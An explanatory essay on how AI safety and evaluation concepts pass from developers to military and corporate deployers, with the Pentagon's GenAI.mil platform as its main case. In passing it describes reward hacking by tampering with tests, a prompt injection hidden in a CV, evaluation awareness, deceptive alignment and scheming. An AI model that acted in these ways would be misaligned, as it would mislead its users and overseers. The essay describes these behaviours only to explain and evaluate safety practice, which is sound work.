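# How AI safety and evaluation concepts reach military and corporate deployers of AI

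## Developers, deployers and the concepts that pass between them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Over the past decade or so, its researchers have developed terms such as alignment, reward hacking and red teaming. Most of the people who deploy AI systems work outside the field. They run claims departments, hospital wards and supply depots, and they seldom read machine learning papers. The researchers' concepts can affect their work only if they learn of them some other way, such as through a standard, a contract clause, a training course or perhaps the memory of an accident.

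An AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or decisions. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or an armed service, that uses an AI system in its own work. The *operator* is the person in that organisation who uses the system or acts on its output.

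Other writers divide the chain differently, which causes some confusion. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, reserves "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a purpose, and uses "user" for the bank at the end of the chain. One organisation can also hold several roles. OpenAI, an example given in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), is a research laboratory that supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot.

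### One model's route to an operator

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, is a convenient case because its links are public. (The Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War.)

The route begins at Google, which trains the Gemini models. Google chooses the training data, the behaviour that training rewards, the tests to run before release and the requests the model should refuse. It knows as much as anyone about the model's weak points, but it cannot know in any detail what a supply clerk will ask the model to do.

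The next party is a cloud provider, in this case another part of the same company. In December 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that its Gemini for Government package would be the first AI product on the platform. The package runs in a cloud that holds the department's authorisation at Impact Level 5, a security grade that covers controlled unclassified information. The authorisation concerns data protection, so a model running in that cloud can still summarise a contract wrongly. Many companies instead use an integrator, a software firm that builds a product on somebody else's model, writes the standing instructions and connects the client's records. These choices are hard to undo. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to move to another.

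A programme office or an IT department then buys the system and sets the terms of its use. For GenAI.mil that was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption and oversight of AI. Such an office knows the organisation's rules, data and workload, but its knowledge of the model's training and testing comes mainly from what the supplier discloses.

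The operator comes last. Google Cloud describes military staff who use Gemini for first drafts of white papers and acquisition frameworks, and who attend training sessions that Google runs jointly with the CDAO. An experienced acquisition officer can probably judge an acquisition framework better than anyone at Google can. The officer decides what to paste in, what to ask and whether to pass the answer on, but may not know how the model was tested. Some operators also build agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps chosen by the model. Users had created more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

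The underlying model also changes, so an operator who has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to learn this again for the next. Nextgov reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived after several weeks in preview. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* recorded the addition of military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, when over 1.7 million people had used the platform.

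Reed and colleagues conclude from such chains that no single party fully understands how the whole system works. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a firm that must explain each of its system's predictions but cannot probe the model it rents. The firm has to assemble its explanation from those its suppliers provide, and the result becomes less trustworthy as the chain gets longer.

### The working vocabulary

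*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers and users intend. The word also refers to research aimed at achieving this. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to clear Friday afternoon, wanting the meetings moved to another day. If the assistant is able to move the meetings but deletes them instead, it has failed to do what the worker intended.

Developers look for such failures, and for lack of ability, with *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They usually run these tests before release. For example, a tester might give a shop's chatbot two hundred invented complaints and count how often it promises a refund that the shop does not give. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. The scores show which model did better on those tasks, but a deployer still has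 to guess how well each would do in its own work. Developers publish many of these results in a *system card*, the report that accompanies a model.

In *red teaming*, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. A tester might pose as a distraught relative and try to talk a hospital's chatbot into giving out a patient's room number. The military used the term before AI researchers adopted it.

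A good test result can mislead. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. Similarly, a coding model rewarded when its programs pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative, just as a speed camera records misleadingly low speeds for motorists who brake for it and accelerate afterwards.

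In *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a job applicant can add a line to a CV in white type on a white page, telling any AI screener to rank this candidate first. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives both the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text, and can treat both as instructions.

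### Why the developer's tests do not settle the matter

A bank that deploys a general-purpose model has more reason to understand safety and evaluation concepts than a driver has to understand braking. Drivers can rely on the manufacturer, which has tested the brakes for what drivers do with them. Regulation tends to follow this pattern where AI controls a physical process, as in self-driving cars, and Reed and colleagues observe that it concentrates on testing and certification before use. But a general-purpose model has no settled use to certify. The deployer decides how to use it, through choices that the developer does not make and often never sees.

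The first of these is the task. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters needs to know how often the model leaves a drug off the list, which a benchmark of medical exam questions doesn't measure. With agents, the deployer also sets the target. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the human user keeps goal autonomy (choosing the end), while the agent has solution autonomy (choosing the means). If a manager tells an agent to reduce the number of open support tickets, the agent can do so by closing tickets unsolved. This is the call-centre problem again, with a measure that the deployer set.

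What a prompt injection can do depends largely on the data and permissions the deployer gives the model. Anyone with the address can try to attack a model that reads incoming email, while strangers have few ways to hide instructions in a firm's own manuals. A hidden instruction that would only produce an odd paragraph from a model limited to drafting text could produce a fraudulent payment if the model can pay invoices. A developer can train a model to resist such attacks, but someone in the deploying organisation has to notice when it is connected to a system such as invoicing.

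The remaining check is a human one. On GenAI.mil, the deployer ordered it. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". How much such a check catches depends on the reviewer's time, knowledge and stamina. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes the check less effective, and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers end up rubber-stamping outputs. In their view, the regulated organisation has to counter this through staff training and the way it arranges the work.

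They also explain why a deployer may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. The supplier may withhold the information, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the combination of several firms' components, in which case it appears only once the system is in use, and no amount of testing by the developer alone would find it. Evaluation awareness is another reason to monitor a system in use, since a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently once deployed.

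None of this removes the developer's responsibility. Reed and colleagues argue that the law should keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible but take more account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which funded their project, is a cloud provider with an interest in how responsibility is divided. Whoever is liable, a bank that doesn't understand prompt injection is unlikely to ask whether its own system is vulnerable to it, although understanding the concept won't by itself give the bank the answer.

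### Three degrees of uptake

Organisations differ widely in how deeply they adopt a safety concept. The three-degree scale used below is a working device, not an established measure.

*Uptake in wording* means that the deployer uses the term. For example, a bank writes in its AI policy that it "red teams its AI systems", but perhaps does little else. *Uptake in procedure* means that the deployer requires a step. The bank requires testers to spend a week attacking each customer-facing system and file a report before it goes live. *Uptake in decisions* means that the deployer chooses differently because of the concept. The testers get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, so the bank removes the chatbot's access to account data, postpones the launch, or buys a different system.

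Evidence that a deployer has adopted a concept is easiest to find in its policies, harder to find in its reports and hardest to find in its decisions. Anyone can search a policy for a word, and an auditor can ask to see a report. Showing that the concept affected a decision requires knowing what a deployer such as a bank would have done otherwise, which organisations rarely record. If a red-team report leads to no change, the system may have been sound, or the report may have gone unread.

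GenAI.mil illustrates the difficulty. When ChatGPT joined the platform, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* quoted OpenAI's head of government sales on "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability". This is only a supplier's wording. The order to verify all outputs goes further by requiring every operator to take a step, but it does not specify who checks what against which source. It is not publicly known whether the checking changes anything. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* pointed out that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessment of the outputs' quality.

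The degrees can also come out of order. A branch manager who refuses to let a chatbot issue refunds because "someone will talk it into it" has made the decision that red teaming is meant to prompt, but may never have heard the term.

### What older research on the spread of ideas adds

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983), the standard work on how new ideas spread, defines diffusion as the communication of an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. It describes five stages, in which a person or organisation learns of an innovation, forms an attitude to it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then looks for confirmation and may still give it up. Uptake in decisions, in the sense above, comes after the decision stage, when a concept already in use changes some choice other than whether to adopt it.

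Rogers's account of knowledge is the part of his work that best fits this subject. He separates awareness that an innovation exists from how-to knowledge, which people need to use it properly, and principles knowledge, which is an understanding of why it works. He describes a two-year campaign to get the housewives of Los Molinos, a Peruvian village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water, in which the health worker persuaded eleven. One woman boiled water every morning because she was ill, and local custom held that the sick must avoid "cold" things, with raw water counted as very cold. She knew nothing about germs, and although her practice was sound, by her reasoning a healthy person had no reason to boil water. An operator who ticks a box marked "output verified" because the form requires it is in much the same position. Rogers writes that people can usually adopt an innovation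 without principles knowledge, but they are more likely to misuse it and may stop using it.

Rogers also documents cases in which people adopt the term but little of the practice. W. W. Charters and Roland Pellegrin followed four schools for a year as they introduced "differentiated staffing", and found that it was "little more than a word for most participants". Other adopters change the innovation itself. In a national survey of American schools, 56 per cent of adopters put only selected parts of an innovation into practice. Rogers calls this re-invention and does not consider it necessarily bad, since another survey found that schools were more likely to keep innovations they had altered. A bank that changes a researcher's concept may therefore be damaging it or adapting it to the bank's needs, and one has to examine the particular change to tell which.

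Safety concepts are also what Rogers calls preventive innovations, which spread slowly because people have only a weak motive to guard against something that might not happen anyway. In his best-known case, an English captain in 1601 gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. Most of them stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Historians cannot fully explain the delay, and rival remedies had supporters, but the navy accepted new ships and guns more readily.

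Much of this research concerns individuals such as farmers and parents, who choose for themselves. *Implementation of a School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Intervention*, which applies the theory to schools, notes that in a hierarchy a few people with power often decide for everyone. Rogers remarks that the people who make a decision in an organisation are often not the ones who carry it out, and he could find only a dozen or so studies of the whole process in organisations. His stages are more useful for identifying where a concept can get stuck than for predicting what will happen to it.

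In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) examine why one organisation gets further with a concept than another. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and they argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their argument starts from individual learning. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second one, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP, partly because they better understood what the concepts meant. On this account, a word is a label for structures already in memory, and someone who lacks those structures can learn the word but be unable to do much with it. A compliance officer who writes "evaluation awareness" into a policy may therefore be acting in good faith, but may lack the knowledge needed to apply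 the term.

An organisation can appoint what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and explains them in terms that colleagues understand. They warn that a gatekeeper may not be enough, because colleagues need some background of their own to use the explanations. They also hold that firms acquire absorptive capacity partly as a by-product of their own research and development, and that a firm that fails to invest early may find it hard to catch up. Their theory is about firms that innovate, so applying it to a bank or an army that rents a finished model is an analogy. If the analogy holds, deployers are likely to find the concepts harder to understand, because they have not done the work through which a developer's staff learned what the concepts mean.

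## How safety terms change meaning in defence and safety engineering

Armed forces have an advantage over most deployers because they have employed safety engineers for decades, and these engineers already use the terms "safety", "evaluation", "red team" and "safety case". But AI developers can mean something different by the same terms. An engineer who reads that a developer has evaluated a model will assume the developer did what engineers do in an evaluation, when it probably did something else. This misunderstanding is hard to notice because few people look up a word they have used throughout their careers.

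### How a safety engineer works

The US military's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882* dates the first edition to July 1969. The main text in use is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* lists a September 2023 amendment to it as current. The 2012 text defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, a definition that does not include whether the system does what its designers intended.

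An engineer first establishes what the system is for, where it will operate and who will use it. The next job is to list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, such as a cracked brake line. The engineer then rates the *mishap*, the harmful event itself, for severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital, a marginal one could cost someone a day's work, and a negligible one would do less than that. The probability levels run from frequent to improbable, and the two ratings together give a level of risk:

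| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme then tries to lower the risk, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so by effectiveness. The most effective is to choose a design without the hazard. Failing that, engineers can alter the design, add a protective device or add a warning. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a programme should avoid relying on these alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Hegseth's order that GenAI.mil users verify every output is a procedure, so it would rank last.

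Once the programme has checked that its measures work, a designated official must accept the remaining risk. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the system's users must agree. The programme keeps a hazard log for as long as the system exists, and a newly discovered hazard needs a new risk acceptance. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the owner of a risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

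### An invented example: the maintenance log

Suppose an army depot uses a language model to summarise vehicle maintenance logs for its mechanics. The depot and its figures are invented. In 1 of every 500 summaries, the model omits a fault that the log records. The depot produces 200 summaries a week, or 10,400 a year, so the model omits about 21 faults a year.

On a benchmark made of similar logs, this model would score 99.8 per cent. The score is useful for choosing between models, since one that scored 99.5 per cent would omit 52 faults a year. But it gives every omission the same weight, whether the missing fault is a torn seat or a cracked brake line. It also doesn't measure what happens after a mechanic reads the summary.

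A safety engineer would start with the vehicle and ask which faults the model drops, whether the mechanic also opens the log, and whether anyone would find the fault some other way before the vehicle goes out. Suppose 1 in 10 of the dropped faults concerns brakes or steering, which makes about two a year. If mechanics find nine in ten of these when they inspect the vehicle, one vehicle leaves the depot with a dangerous defect about every five years. If one such vehicle in twenty has a fatal crash, the depot can expect roughly one fatal crash a century. An engineer would probably rate this as catastrophic but remote, which is a serious risk in the table. The other nineteen faults a year, if they are all torn seats and broken cab lights, are frequent but negligible, which is a medium risk.

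Now suppose the mechanics come to trust the summaries and stop inspecting for faults the summary doesn't mention. About two vehicles a year then leave with dangerous defects, and the expected rate rises to one fatal crash a decade. That would mean several fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, so the probability becomes "occasional" and the risk becomes "high", even though the model is the same and still scores 99.8 per cent on the benchmark.

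The engineer's remedies also differ from the developer's. A developer would try to train a better model. The depot could instead copy the fault codes from the log into the mechanic's job sheet and use the model only for the description around them. Or it could install a simple program that checks each summary against the log and blocks it if any code is missing. A notice reading "always check the log" would be cheaper, but it would depend on the mechanics who have stopped checking.

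### What a developer tests for

Developers of the most capable models offer one model to anybody with an account, so they can't list its uses, let alone the hazards of each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers' safety frameworks work without such a list. A developer picks a few abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and runs evaluations to find out whether the model has reached it. If the model can't give such help, it doesn't matter who uses it or why. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

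The inability argument covers every use at once, which no hazard analysis can do, but it works only for harms that require ability. At the depot, the model fails by not being able enough. A weak model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still drop more faults than a strong one.

The two fields also set different thresholds for "catastrophic". Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while MIL-STD-882E classifies a single death as catastrophic. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it found no catastrophic risk in a model, and a depot commander could take this to mean that the model won't cause a fatal truck accident.

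AI researchers also use "safety" to mean alignment, a term that appears in a Pentagon memo in the phrase "imperfect alignment". But a system, like a chainsaw, can do exactly what its users intend and still be hazardous.

### How red teams and safety cases changed

The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which one group played the Soviet side so that commanders could test their own plans and forces. Computer security specialists adopted the idea. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a red team in that field as one that stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red teaming has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to adjust the model's safeguards.

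In AI red-teaming, the object of the test is a model rather than an organisation. A red-team exercise at a military headquarters shows an officer whether the staff noticed the attack. A developer's red-team report doesn't include that information, because the developer didn't test the staff. Khlaaf and West think the closest engineering equivalent is stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to find out how it fails. Even then, they argue, testers need to know the system's intended use to judge which failures are hazardous.

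The meaning of "evaluation" has changed in a similar way. Military testers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it does its job in its operating environment without unacceptable risk. A developer's evaluation can be rigorous without involving either, since it may not start from a specification or a particular job.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues trace their wider spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that they followed design rules, and critics objected that this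 didn't make anyone think about the safety of the whole system. The UK Ministry of Defence now requires a safety case for all equipment it acquires.

AI researchers took up the method in earnest in 2024, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, made it a research programme. They kept the idea of an argument backed by evidence but, in Feakins and colleagues' view, mostly left out the system's history. A conventional safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. The AI versions concentrate on the moment of release, when developers argue that a finished model is safe because tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. This criticism is a little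 unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention safety cases that developers start before building a system and update throughout its life, though their main example is the decision to deploy.

Khlaaf and West also identify a change in the role of the safety case. Engineers get the safety target from a risk analysis, then write a safety case to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West point out that in Google DeepMind's safety framework, the safety case helps to set the target. This weakens the check, because the people arguing that the system is good enough also influence what counts as good enough.

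The older practice does not always work. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry, although most practitioners believe in them.

### The charge of co-option

Khlaaf and West think the changes of meaning do damage in defence. They wrote their paper for the AI Now Institute, which is not neutral on the subject. In an earlier post, the institute held that the lack of evidence for safety supported a moratorium on military uses of AI. The paper is combative, but its argument has definite steps.

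Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis, held that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society should decide which are tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. No public body has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers have set their own limits instead, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify loose ones.

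A company that says it has a "safety case" gives the impression that it meets military standards. An official responsible for managing risk may believe this and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, Khlaaf and West argue that a model's performance on puzzles or generic tasks is not evidence that it can be trusted to gather intelligence or select targets. They conclude that capability evaluations and red teaming are a "weak substitute" for established military testing.

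They are right on this central point. At the depot, no dangerous-capability test or general benchmark would have revealed that the mechanics had stopped inspecting brakes. Buhl and colleagues would probably not disagree, since they offer their own outline only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

The other steps in the argument are weaker. The paper's main examples of harm come from press reports about the Israeli military. In one, AI models transcribed and translated intercepted conversations in Arabic, a language in which such models were known to be inaccurate. In another, an algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. If the reports are accurate, these systems were badly unsuited to their tasks. But the argument also depends on someone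 having skipped proper testing because a developer's evaluation had reassured them, and the examples don't show that.

Khlaaf and West also idealise the past, since the process that set the probability levels in MIL-STD-882 fell short of democratic deliberation. According to 2005 slides in the archive of the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the levels were "Done by committee (like a camel)". The one-in-a-million figure originated with munitions and appealed because it seemed unapproachable. Even so, the official who accepts a risk under the military standard does not work for the contractor, whereas a developer that follows its own framework both sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

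Khlaaf and West concede that the weakening may be inadvertent. Feakins and colleagues find many of the same departures from engineering practice, but they credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing methods and call for closer collaboration. The word "co-option" implies that the weakening is deliberate, but neither paper establishes this.

### Models without a specification

Defenders of the newer methods have a good reply, part of which military researchers supplied before Khlaaf and West wrote. In a Naval Postgraduate School report, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that engineers traditionally verify software by comparing its behaviour with a specification. Nobody writes such a specification for a machine learning system. Its developers choose the training data and a training objective, and the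 behaviour follows from these. Kroll and Berzins ask what an engineer should then verify the system against. They add that no set of test data can cover everything in the world, so performance in use will be lower than in testing. The depot's figure of 1 in 500 was therefore optimistic if it came from a laboratory.

Engineers can't estimate a software function's failure rate from past records as they can a pump's, so MIL-STD-882E (2012) has them consider how much control the software has as well as how severe a mishap could be. The depot's summariser would probably count as "Influential", a category for software that provides information for an operator's decisions. Since a mishap could kill, the programme would have to analyse the software's requirements and architecture and carry out in-depth safety testing. But nobody has written the kind of requirements the analyst needs for a general-purpose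 model.

The Pentagon calls it imperative, on its *System Safety Engineering* web page, to develop the discipline further to deal with AI and autonomy. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in their slides, *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard of that name and was considering whether to revise it, replace parts of it or cancel it. The slides do not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI. A Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement issued in May still refers to the standard.

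The reply is sound for the model, but it doesn't excuse the depot, which can write a specification for its own use that requires every open fault in the log to appear in the summary. Anyone who can read the log and the summary can check a sample. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, agrees that testing every possible use of an AI system would be "a virtually infinite task". He recommends the method used to test new aircraft. Testers begin with the conditions in which they have most confidence, often a single short flight around the airfield, and move outwards step by step. The results determine what ordinary pilots may do. The depot could begin with routine service logs for one type of truck and add other vehicles only when the results justified it.

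GenAI.mil is a harder case because its users decide what to ask, so there is no single use to specify. Capability evaluations don't solve this problem either, since they don't establish whether the model is reliable enough for any of the work. The department would have to pick out the uses in which an error could hurt someone and analyse those separately.

The reply also concerns misbehaviour that a model has learned. Conventional hazard analysis traces how a broken part, a design flaw or a human error could lead to harm. Engineers don't normally need to ask whether a component such as a pump behaves differently when somebody is testing it, but a model with evaluation awareness might. Khlaaf and West regard much of the concern about models' intentions as speculative, but learned misbehaviour need not involve anything like an intention. Suppose the developer rewarded the depot's model for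 summaries that readers rated highly, and the readers liked short ones. The model could learn to leave faults out of its summaries of long logs. An engineer who looked only for broken parts or coding errors would miss the problem, because there would be none to find.

Feakins and colleagues show that the older framework can cover such problems. Their example safety case treats deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, like any other hazardous event. It calls for evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Most of that evidence has to come from AI research, although the structure of the case comes from safety engineering.

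That evidence is still thin by engineering standards. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported cutting the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Khlaaf and West's paper includes the four-level scale that engineers use for protective functions, such as an automatic shutdown. At the lowest level, the function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest no more than 0.01 per cent. The two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable, and evaluation awareness makes it doubtful that a rate measured in tests would hold in use. Even taken at face value, a failure rate just under 1 per cent would reach only the second-lowest level.

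## What benchmark scores and system cards tell a company

A company that wants to use an AI model usually starts with what the developer publishes about it, mainly benchmark scores and a system card. Suppose a home insurer wants a chatbot to tell policyholders what their policies cover. It needs to know how often the chatbot would wrongly tell a customer that their policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer and its figures are invented.

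### An insurer reads a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, opens by explaining that the two names refer to one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This hardly matters to the insurer, but a security consultancy might find that the version it can buy refuses part of its ordinary work. The consultancy should also check which version was tested for any score it relies on.

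Cards can also help a company decide whether to upgrade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long pieces of office work. It is often more useful to know where a new model is worse. According to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, that model followed instructions better than Opus 4.6 but was worse at finding several separate facts in a very long text. If the insurer's policies run to eighty pages, with exclusions scattered through them, it should test for this before switching.

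Much of the rest covers topics the insurer isn't asking about. Besides benchmarks, the 232-page Opus 4.7 card includes alignment tests, assessments of the model's own welfare, and checks under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic also states some conclusions by comparison. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new alignment properties of concern. A compliance officer who wants to know what "very low" means would have to start with the assessment of Fable 5.

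The insurer can't learn from a system card how often its own chatbot will be wrong. The chatbot may also lack some of the safeguards in the developer's own app. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that these can be missing when another firm connects to the model through an API, the interface that lets one program use another.

A system card can change after release. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three rounds of changes between 6 and 17 February. One lowered a benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent, a difference too small to matter to a buyer. Another narrowed a commitment from "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", to match the wording in an earlier card. A company that saved the card on the first day would have a copy with the broader commitment.

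No published study seems to examine who reads system cards at the companies that deploy the models. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect every customer to finish one, since its Transparency Hub offers what it calls "accessible highlights". The hub's table for Opus 4.7 is short partly because it refers readers to the system card for capabilities and to the usage policy for acceptable uses. Some laws require suppliers to provide documentation, but that doesn't ensure that anyone at the company receiving it reads it.

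### Benchmark scores as grounds for rejection

Researchers know more about how practitioners use benchmark scores. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The team recruited them through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. It asked what purpose benchmarks served in their work, how they chose them, and what risks came with basing decisions on them, and sorted 521 passages from the transcripts by theme. Everyone interviewed had either used benchmarks or decided against using them, so the study is better evidence of how people familiar with benchmarks reason about them than of how common any practice is.

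People in all three fields used benchmarks to tell whether one model or version was better than another, but they differed over what a good score justified. In academic research, a higher score was often enough, and one interviewee said a paper that failed to beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People who worked on products needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for judging which of two people is healthier.

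Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low benchmark score can stop a deployment but a high score doesn't guarantee one. One software developer they interviewed, though, had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, and another interviewee got nervous when people proposed to launch because of one. Using scores mainly to reject models is sensible. A model that fails a test of basic insurance terms is unlikely to serve an insurer's customers well, but one that passes may still misread an exclusion.

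Interviewees said the problem was that the benchmark's task differed from their own. A researcher working on medical models said that multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how clinics work. Hardy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which matched the accuracy that developers had measured against experts' labels. An interviewee who worked on safety features found public benchmarks unsuitable because the company had its own policy on what counted as safe.

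Several interviewees had therefore built their own evaluations. One had subject experts write the grading rules, revise them and see how each revision affected the grades. But a chief technology officer said his company didn't automate its evaluation at all, because the improvements it was looking for were too nuanced.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reached similar results from interviews with 19 practitioners who mostly build products on other firms' models. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the practitioners' organisations ranged from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Some practitioners used public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, but none reported running a full benchmark suite on a product, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless". Twelve began with "vibe checks", or informal trials of the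 system. Fifteen brought in domain experts, and seventeen collected feedback from users.

Models have improved a great deal since both sets of interviews, so particular complaints about weak models may be out of date. But even if every model got full marks on a general benchmark, a company still couldn't tell from the scores how well a model would do a specific job. The insurer also couldn't use the scores to draw up a shortlist, because they would all be the same.

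### The same model in a different product

A benchmark score for an agent measures a model together with a particular *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, documents and tools. The insurer's chatbot will have a different scaffold. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe two imaginary clinical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

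Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. Knowing M is enough to predict B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much the scaffold matters in practice, so they ran a small test.

The study tested three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, in four scaffolds. The first was a plain chatbot. The second had the model ask clarifying questions before answering, the third had it propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth told it to help the user check the answer. This produced 180 transcripts, 15 for each pairing of model and scaffold. Two outside coders scored the transcripts without knowing which scaffold each came from. One of their measures, scored from 0 to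 2, was *verification support*, meaning how well the output brings out the assumptions and uncertainties that a user needs to check it.

With the fourth scaffold, Claude's average for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four scaffolds. Llama responded only weakly, and it scored highest as a plain chatbot. A company that developed its checking instructions on Claude and then used them unchanged with GPT-4o could lose the whole benefit.

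The test involved no live deployment, and with 15 transcripts per pairing it could have missed a modest effect. It isn't surprising that a model told to help with checking did so. The more informative result is that the same instructions had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, although that is a much older model than the Claude in the test. So a result from one combination of model and scaffold may not transfer to another. Measuring how well benchmark scores predict performance in real companies would require results from those companies.

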